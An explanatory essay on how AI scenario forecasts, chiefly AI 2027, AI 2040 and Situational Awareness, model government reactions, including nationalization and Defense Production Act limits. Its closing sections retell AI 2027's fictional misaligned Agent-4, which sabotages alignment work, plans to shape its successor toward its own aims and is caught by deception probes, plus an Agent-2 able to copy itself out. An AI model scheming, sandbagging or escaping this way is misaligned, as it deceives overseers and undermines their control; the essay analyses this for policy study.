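# How AI scenario forecasts branch on government reaction to rising capability

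## What a scenario forecast is and where governments enter it

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as a plausible or likely course of events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read example about artificial intelligence (AI), follows a fictional American company month by month from mid-2025 until its systems surpass human beings. In such forecasts, a government often learns how capable the newest systems are and has to react. It may let the companies race on, slow them down, take command of them or shut their machines off, and much of the rest of the story depends on its choice. No government has yet faced this situation in full, so forecasters have to assume the reaction, guess it or leave it out.

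### The AI terms these stories rely on

The writers share a rough picture of how AI advances. Companies train and run AI models on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure compute in single arithmetic operations, and estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. They also estimate that about half of past progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms, which human researchers have had to invent. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow once AI systems did the inventing, because better systems would do research faster and so produce still better systems. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says that in their story this loop takes about a year to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to superintelligence, meaning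 AI better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers cannot write goals into a model directly, so they train it and then judge from its behaviour whether the training worked. A government may therefore have to act on warning signs that experts still dispute. The front-runner's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that American companies were something like six months ahead of Chinese ones. Time that a company spends looking for misalignment shortens its lead, and the fictional presidents in these scenarios have to decide how much of the lead to give up.

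### Point forecasts, foresight exercises and recommendations

The most familiar kind of prediction is the point forecast, which answers one question with one number or date. In 80,000 Hours' podcast *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, meaning he thought it as likely to happen before then as after. Anyone can check such a forecast against the calendar, but it doesn't describe decisions by presidents, rivals or anyone else.

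Scenario forecasters commit themselves to much more. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step of *AI 2027* was his team's best guess at what was most likely to happen next. The year in the title is easy to mistake for a point forecast. In November 2025, the team added a note to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode can be earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks an event could happen soon but might also take a very long time.

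Foresight exercises describe several possible futures without claiming which is likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office built its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how fast capability would grow and how far nations would cooperate. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, producing 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses the same approach with six uncertainties. The experts did not choose scenarios for their probability, and the office does not estimate it, so having five scenarios does not mean "Take-Off" has a one-in-five chance. The Centre for Future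 Generations, a European think tank, likewise presents the five futures in *The future of AI* as varied starting points that officials can use to test a policy.

A recommendation can look just like a scenario forecast. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team published a second long story with dates and statistics, about an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours, its authors give this plan or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Parts of the story are still forecasts. In the story, superintelligence would arrive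 in 2030 without the agreement, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

### Asking "what would happen next"

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting at the present day, with the first period ending in mid-2025. They repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They did this many times, until they had a story they found plausible. The drafts drew on trend extrapolations, the results of about 25 tabletop exercises (simulations in which people play governments, labs and other parties in a scripted crisis) and comments from over 100 people.

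The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the early chapters are better grounded than the later ones. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI systems in the story speed up the research that produces their successors, and the team thought it plausible that the year's advances would come up to about five times faster or slower than depicted. The government's most important decisions all fall in this later, less certain period.

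The method also makes stories too calm, as Lifland explained on AXRP. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month, an author who writes down the likeliest development each month will always leave it out. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few wild events, although critics could have attacked each added event as improbable. The method would probably leave out an abrupt government order for the same reason.

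The *AI 2027* team first finished the ending in which the race continues, then wrote a hopeful alternative, the slowdown ending, from roughly the same premises. Lifland gave two main reasons for adding it. The team wanted to know what success would look like if they took success as given, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. The race ending therefore describes what would happen next, whereas the slowdown ending describes what would have to happen for things to go well. Readers can easily miss this difference because the two endings appear side by side at the bottom of the same web page.

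### Branch points, branch weights and the price of detail

A branch point is the moment in a scenario where one decision sends the story down different paths. A branch weight is the probability that a forecaster gives to one path. In the race branch, government and labs continue at or near full speed after the alarm. In the slowdown branch, a lab, a state or an agreement deliberately holds development back for safety. The tree below starts from such an alarm. Its numbers are invented, and each figure in brackets is the chance of that new detail given everything above it.

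| | Race branch | Slowdown branch |
|---|---|---|
| Branch weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| With one detail | The state takes charge of the lab's security (0.5): 0.30 | The president orders the slowdown, rather than the lab choosing it (0.5): 0.20 |
| With two details | The nearest rival also stays within three months (0.4): 0.12 | The slowdown also lasts at least a year (0.25): 0.05 |

The rule behind the table is that the probability of a path is the product of its steps:

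P(branch, detail 1, detail 2) = P(branch) × P(detail 1 | branch) × P(detail 2 | branch, detail 1)

Each added detail lowers a story's probability unless the detail is certain. The two finished stories together have a probability of 0.17, and the other 0.83 belongs to variants that nobody wrote down. These figures assume the alarm happens. If it has only an even chance of happening, every figure in the table halves. The probability of the race branch, given the alarm, stays at 0.60 however much detail the story adds. So if a critic shows that the rival would probably fall further behind, the story becomes less likely, but the probability of the branch may not change.

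Lifland defends *AI 2027* along these lines, saying that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as how far the government gets involved, and then filled in specifics they knew to be improbable. For example, they had to pick particular goals for their misaligned AI, and he recalls giving that choice perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

Readers do not naturally discount a story in this way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writing a scenario in detail can lead its author to overrate it, because people judge events they can easily imagine to be more likely. Researchers writing for the American think tank Brookings (2020) warned planners about anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts all the later ones, and thought it more likely when planners use a single scenario. Stating the probabilities in the text would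 help, but the AI Futures Project finds it awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a person can.) Forecasters tend to put such numbers in footnotes, supplements and interviews instead.

Branch weights add up to one only if the author has drawn every branch, and any outcome without a branch gets no weight. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the chart of government options in *AI 2040* is incomplete. For example, it lacks a path on which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China will follow. A reader commenting under the announcement pointed out that it also lacks nationalization, in which the US government takes ownership or command of frontier AI development.

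### Three ways to write the state into the story

Some authors decide in advance what the government will do. *AI 2040* assumes, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, that the government follows the scenario's recommendations. Such a scenario can show where a policy might lead, but it is not evidence that any government would adopt the policy.

Other scenarios branch on what the government does. In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to race on or slow down. An author who branches a forecast this way should say how likely each path is and who in the government gets to decide. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the executive branch as essentially the only actor that can stop the leading company. In a footnote, they dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. This is a substantial claim about American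 government, and it affects the structure of the forecast, because if a court order or a statute could halt a lab, the story would have more branch points, and they would come at other times.

The remaining option is to leave the state out by design. The Government Office for Science wrote its five futures without any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each and see what it would change. Other governments still compete and cooperate in them, and global cooperation is one of the six uncertainties. When the office warns of serious and even existential harms "without government intervention", it is describing this baseline, not predicting that ministers will do nothing.

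One document can combine these treatments. *AI 2040* gives an American president five plans to choose from, which makes the government's response a decision, and then tells the story of the preferred plan at length, which makes that response an assumption.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project presents a policy proposal as a story to test it. In this method, which it calls scenario scrutiny, the writer tries to describe a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and notes where this is difficult. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan, whereas the essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures.

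The team applies the test to the advice to beat China in a race to AGI. Whoever writes the next chapter must say what the United States does with a one-year lead, whether that is sabotage, a licensing deal or nothing in particular, and the advice leaves this open. The team also considers a law that makes AI companies liable for harm in the crisis of *AI 2027*, where a company has a possibly misaligned system that speeds up its research fifty-fold and a Chinese rival two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier on, but it does little to settle whether the company should switch the system off. The test also revealed a problem with the team's own plan for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built AI that could replace its best programmers. Much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so the team revised an earlier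 chapter to include a crash programme to develop it.

For a story about governments, the most useful part of the test is a question the team recommends asking at every step: "Is the world in equilibrium?" They mean whether every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. An author who has two rivals sign a treaty should then ask how each might cheat. One reader objected under the post that the question fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, since a public insult could shift American policy massively without changing the country's incentives. The team partly allows for this in a footnote, where they accept that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate and ask only that authors state the reasons. That is a reasonable rule for writing scenarios, but it doesn't explain how to estimate the probability that a leader will act on a whim.

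The team does not claim that a plan is good because it survives the test. They compare it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which does not by itself earn anyone the contract. *AI 2040* also does not apply the test to the step that matters most for predicting governments. It assumes that Washington adopts the plan and works out in detail what follows. The team's own post lists as a weakness any actor who departs from its incentives for no apparent reason, so by that standard the assumption needs an argument too.

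## Situational Awareness and the prediction that the state takes over the labs

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that Washington will act of its own accord. He expects fear for national security to push the American government to take charge of frontier AI, whoever is president. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that the series relied on a lot of speculation but found it a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley.

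In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects one outcome, a government-led effort to build superintelligence, which he calls The Project. The chapter has no split between a race and a slowdown. He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", although he also thinks The Project is the only sane option.

### How alarm turns into a government project

Aschenbrenner expects rising capability to begin the process that leads to a state takeover. Each new generation of models shocks more people, until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. He also expects a frightening demonstration along the way, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself.

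Officials then see the military stakes. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He also expects Washington to learn that China has a formidable programme of its own, or that Chinese spies have got into the American labs. He thinks the discovery of spying is a likely trigger for government action because it would concern every senator.

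In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that private companies seem unfit to control superintelligence. A company probably cannot protect its models from a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing them its top priority. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. A chief executive who commanded superintelligence might also have the means to overthrow the government. Nor does Aschenbrenner trust competing start-ups with safety decisions. He imagines a lab whose tests for misalignment come back ambiguous just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He considers regulation as an alternative but thinks it is too slow for an intelligence explosion.

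The last step is The Project, which Aschenbrenner says might or might not be literal nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll. He expects "a more suave orchestration" in which the labs agree, more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), to merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Their relationship to the Pentagon would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Shareholders might still own the companies, but the government would control the work. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

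| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Models outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving, and AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
| 2027/28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
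| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

In this forecast, the government's decision varies only in its timing and quality. Aschenbrenner names three things he cannot predict: when the government will act, which allies will join and whether the project will be competent. An early start would leave a couple of years to secure the labs and prepare officials. A late start would come during the intelligence explosion, after thieves had taken the models.

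### From "needs to" to "will"

Most of the chapter explains why the United States would need a government project, but the prediction also requires officials to notice the need, agree on the remedy and have the power to carry it out. Aschenbrenner calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and expects its response to be late and clumsy. He uses historical analogies to argue that it will come anyway.

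The prediction is also conditional, since Aschenbrenner writes that the state will step in if he and his colleagues are right about what they are building. Kannegieter (2024) challenges that premise in *AI Timelines and National Security*, arguing that the essay's assumptions about AGI by 2027 need further scrutiny. Even if the dates are wrong, a takeover could still follow whenever the technology arrives.

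Aschenbrenner calls The Project inevitable but gives no probability for it. If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance, given the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. For the chain to be 90 per cent likely, each step would need a probability of about 97 per cent. The last step looks the weakest, because frightened officials could instead order the labs to stop or seek a treaty before building anything, and the chapter does not explain why they would reject both options.

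### The pandemic, the bomb and the bomber

Aschenbrenner's most personal analogy is with Covid-19. In late February 2020 he despaired because almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously. Within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. This is good evidence that a government can ignore a warning for a long time and then act on a very large scale. But hospital admissions were easy to count, whereas experts may still disagree about whether a model is dangerous when officials have to act. Governments also responded to the pandemic by closing businesses, paying people to stay at home and buying vaccines from companies that remained private, so it is at least as good a precedent for an emergency halt as for a state-run project.

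Aschenbrenner's main model for The Project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility early, but officials brushed him off. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, but Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant. In 1941 the committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only that December. This history supports Aschenbrenner's claim that scientists agree first and the state follows late. But by December 1941 Europe had been at war for two years and the United States was about to join, so the case does not show that scientific agreement would have been enough in peacetime. Aschenbrenner expects The Project to form even without a major war.

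The bigger difference is who started the work. The Mint commentary *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that AI development is the opposite of the bomb project, because the American government started and oversaw that project and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze, in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a 2026 newspaper column, adds that the main actors today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials made the bomb. It is also not obvious that AI development needs the state's money. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak. That would be about $100 billion today, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre venture. The Project would have to absorb companies that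 already have investors, customers and rivals, whereas Roosevelt had no bomb industry to take over.

The nuclear comparison also bears on Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) agrees that the comparison usefully highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. However, an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she notes that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with this. Moving command from a chief executive to a president could still leave it in one person's hands. Gibbons also points out that AI would typically cause harm after a company releases a model and people misuse it, while nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

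Officials have taken up the Manhattan Project analogy, whatever its flaws. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That makes the sombre debate in Washington that Aschenbrenner predicts more plausible, although using the analogy is a much smaller step than merging the labs.

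Boeing is a closer fit for the form he expects. The company built the B-29 and later bombers with the military, then used that experience to make the 707 airliner. Today it can sell its stealth aircraft only to the government but sells civilian jets freely, so the state can control a weapon without owning its maker. But a bomber and an airliner are separate machines, while an AI company may serve soldiers and office workers with the same model. That would make military use harder to separate from civilian use and give the government a reason to control both.

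### What American law would allow

Aschenbrenner leaves the legal details as "a story for another day". The law most often mentioned is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title II of the act let the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. A forced takeover would need this power. But Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the same service, told a House panel that Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953.

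Title I of the Defense Production Act is still in force and contains two powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined them after the defence secretary threatened to use the act against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to allow two military uses of its model. The first power, which is well established, lets the government require a company to serve it before other customers. Under the second, the president can compel companies to accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of his choosing. Governments have barely used this broader power since the Korean War. It might let him reserve data centres for one national project, as a fictional president does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but no court has ruled on that.

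Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it demands a lab's current model without the usual restrictions on use, it can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, though the company can answer that the restrictions are part of the product. A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks much more like a new product. The regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, and the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague statutes. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, since a company might claim that its training choices express its values.

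Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended it only until 11 December, as the trade group ASA reported in *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not stop a takeover, because a president who wanted The Project could declare a national emergency, but he would have to act openly.

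A president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cut off foreign users or investors, but it fits poorly with taking command of an American company because it covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, an unofficial reference, lists the act's powers in a declared emergency as blocking transactions, freezing assets and restricting access to American technology. Reading the act more broadly also became riskier when the Supreme Court ruled against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, which rested on it.

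The strongest precedent against a seizure is the steel case of April 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when he acts against its will. Title II was still in force, but Truman had not followed its procedures and did not rely on it. A president seeking to seize a lab today would have less statutory support than Truman could have claimed. The law firm Jones Walker thinks Jackson's framework also raises questions about a milder order that forced a lab to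 remove its safety controls.

The Court decided the steel case in about eight weeks. That was fast for a court, but in an intelligence explosion eight weeks could be a company's entire lead. Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and to seek a temporary order that a judge can sometimes grant within days. So *AI 2027* may be too quick to dismiss the courts as slow, at least where a company is willing to sue.

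Congress could remove most of these obstacles, and it has done something similar before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of fissionable material and the main plants that produced it, and made nuclear information secret by default. It is the clearest American precedent for reserving a whole technology for the state. But the government had built and paid for those plants itself, so there was little private property to take. With AI, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at such a lab, points out that the labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, buildings, turbines and computers. The state could seize all of those, but it could not easily stop the researchers from resigning.

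Consent avoids many of these problems, and the Trump administration has already used it elsewhere. It bought shares in the chipmaker Intel, with the company's agreement, using money Congress had appropriated for semiconductors. Even so, senators have questioned the Pentagon's legal authority to buy stakes, and Lawfare quotes no firm answer. Threats can help produce consent, and Rozenshtein cites the former judge James Baker's observation that merely having a possible legal power can give a government enough leverage to get its way. Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger is plausible because a president could not lawfully seize the labs on his own but could make refusal expensive and its consequences uncertain.

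### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives a rival forecast. It calls the Manhattan Project picture "unrealistic and reductive", citing the industry's more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It expects the government to choose from many policy levers and use them one after another as its security concerns grow, with total nationalization only as a last resort. Regulation and nationalization would become hard to tell apart. In a reply to a reader, the group adds that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. A government that can already read a lab's test results, vet its staff and block a release has little reason to buy the company as well.

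The two forecasts are closer than the criticism suggests, since Aschenbrenner also expects contracts more than confiscation. He expects a decisive moment after which the labs merge, while Convergence Analysis expects a gradual accumulation of measures that could leave several labs competing, each under heavier obligations. Anyone can check whether the labs have merged, but that can't settle the disagreement yet because Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028.

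In June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gave a more detailed version of the gradual forecast, in three stages. The government first gains visibility through testing, reporting and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then makes permission conditional, gaining a say over risky deployments and model releases. Finally, it integrates the labs into its own operations through classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs. Four kinds of event could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

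The article predicts that the American route to state control will stay indirect, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that nobody could resolve quickly. It argues that China has less need for formal seizure because the state can already steer companies through licences, procurement, computing power and party channels. Seizure would also risk driving away the researchers who make the labs valuable. The article warns that each government may read the other's soft measures as proof of a military programme, and that American lab leaders encourage this reading with their nuclear analogies. If so, a prediction like Aschenbrenner's could help bring about the race it describes.

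A lab at the third stage would look a lot like part of The Project. It would do classified work at secure sites, and the government would direct some of its capacity, but the labs would not have merged.

### One project or several

Whether a merger would be wise affects whether it will happen, because officials will hear the arguments too. The research group Forethought compared a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it labelled a rough research note. The group found it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively guessed that centralizing would be bad because it would increase the risk of concentrating power.

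The first argument for a single project is that American labs would no longer have to cut corners to stay ahead of each other. Forethought thinks this effect may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, regulation could restrain several labs without merging them, and competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. Racing with China would continue, and it might get worse if Beijing took the merger as a sign that the United States intended to race.

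Security is the other main argument for merging the labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on 12 months of research, asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It concludes that the state must get more deeply involved, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. One site is easier to guard than five, but a crash programme might employ just as many people, any of whom could leak, and the government could instead help a handful of labs meet a high security standard. Security is therefore a strong reason for government help but a weaker one for a merger.

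*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, warns that a single project could use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, though it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. On the danger of concentrated power, Aschenbrenner argues that American laws, courts and norms have restrained the armed forces for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. This is a fair comparison of track records, but the restraints on the armed forces include generals' ability to refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner notes that by this stage AI would have replaced most lab employees, so a chief executive could attempt a coup without their cooperation. Replacing people who could refuse orders would also weaken the checks on a president.

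Later work has moved from whether to centralize towards how to do it safely. Forethought recommended this shift because either arrangement could be good or bad. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a US government takeover and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) examined a project shared between governments, although the group does not currently plan to continue that research. A halfway design could have one project do only the most expensive stage of training, under close monitoring, and let private companies compete to build products on the result.

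Outside the security world, people disagree about whether the state should have a role at all. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both ownership and softer arrangements such as equity stakes, on the ground that central control harms competition and innovation. On the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to expropriate the companies partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state, which Aschenbrenner wants to run the project. Because "nationalization" can mean opposite things, a forecaster who predicts it should specify which part of the government would be in command and what it would want the labs to do.

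## AI 2027 and the vote between racing and slowing down

Aschenbrenner expected frightened officials to take over the labs. In *AI 2027*, which appeared ten months after his essays, officials consider a takeover but reject it, then gradually gain control through a contract. The ending depends on a committee vote. The story follows two fictional competitors, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In late 2025, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain numbers its models from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and from Agent-1 onwards each one helps build its successor.

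### From a defence contract to the theft of Agent-2

In late 2026 the American government takes a small first step when the Department of Defense quietly begins hiring OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" about the type of contract and chose one to be concrete. The choice matters because Washington later gains most of its control over the company by adding terms to this contract. China has already gone further. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalize AI research and to merge the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent.

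In January 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-2 triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that the model might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company. Only about 250 people are supposed to know everything it can do, 200 at OpenBrain and 50 in government. Five of the officials come from the US AI Safety Institute, the agency that tests models, and the rest come from the White House, the defence and energy departments and a cybersecurity agency.

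OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February, partly because only the White House could stop it. Officials care most about hacking, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization, which Aschenbrenner thought inevitable. The president's advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he rejects it, adding only security requirements to the contract.

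The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents, who copy Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in under two hours. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has cut its main data centres off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The US government treats the theft as a problem of security and rivalry, and it doesn't prompt anyone in the story to ask whether the stolen model was safe.

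By May the president has seen an early version of Agent-3. His advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about the implications. To guard against spies, the contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The process sidelines or removes some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathize with AI safety and so might become whistleblowers. America's allies know little. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment.

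In July, the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the president backs OpenBrain. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model. Outside evaluators get it a week before the release, and one of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons. The retrained copy appears frighteningly good at guiding amateurs in designing such weapons. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization, yet no official in the story tries to delay the release.

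### The alarm of August 2027

In August, OpenBrain's AI systems make its research about 25 times faster, and the White House finally understands what this means. Defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy defenceless. The president asks whether the systems are on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they obey.

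Officials believe they must keep going or lose to China, although OpenBrain's net approval is falling towards minus 40 per cent. They offer the public job training and unemployment insurance while concentrating on the race. They tighten limits on chip exports, order OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and wiretap its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also give the Five Eyes allies, with whom the United States shares intelligence, limited access to Agent-3.

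The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the US lead is in danger. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10. The Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers the risk of a rogue AI, mainly that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign power, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but Washington prefers to extend its lead, and China's diplomatic approaches produce no agreement.

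These plans limit what officials are ready to do two months later. In the slowdown ending, officials carry out the plan to combine compute, and both endings finish with a treaty. No one is shown using the emergency shutdown system in either ending.

### What the committee knows

In September OpenBrain completes Agent-4. It runs 300,000 copies, each about 50 times as fast as a human, and they produce a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Readers learn that Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor serve its own aims. The people in the story have to infer this from three kinds of evidence:

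- Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it. That would make sense if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work.
- Probes, which are detectors trained to recognise particular thoughts inside a model, often find Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its task gives it no reason to.
- Researchers have deliberately built deceptive models and found that training does not reliably remove the deception or reveal it.

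Each finding could have an innocent explanation. Probes can raise false alarms, and the experiments with deceptive models show that OpenBrain could miss a plot, but not that one exists. The sceptics add that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data centre. The AI Futures Project describes the case as having "no smoking gun".

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, but DeepCent is two months behind. Algorithmic research now moves 50 times faster than it would with people alone, so two months of work equals 100 months, or more than eight years, of human progress. The company's leaders are interested in a pause but fear that pausing alone would hand the future to China.

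In the *AI 2027* scenario, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House worries that the AI is misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful and that people are losing their jobs.

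### Who votes, and on what

The government responds by expanding the contract again to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. Concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

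AI 2027 does not list the committee's members or reveal how each one votes. It mentions no seat for Congress, a judge or an outside scientist. The executives and senior defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power if research slowed, so they have a personal reason to find the evidence weak.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, while in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two of the ten voters would have to change sides to turn one result into the other.

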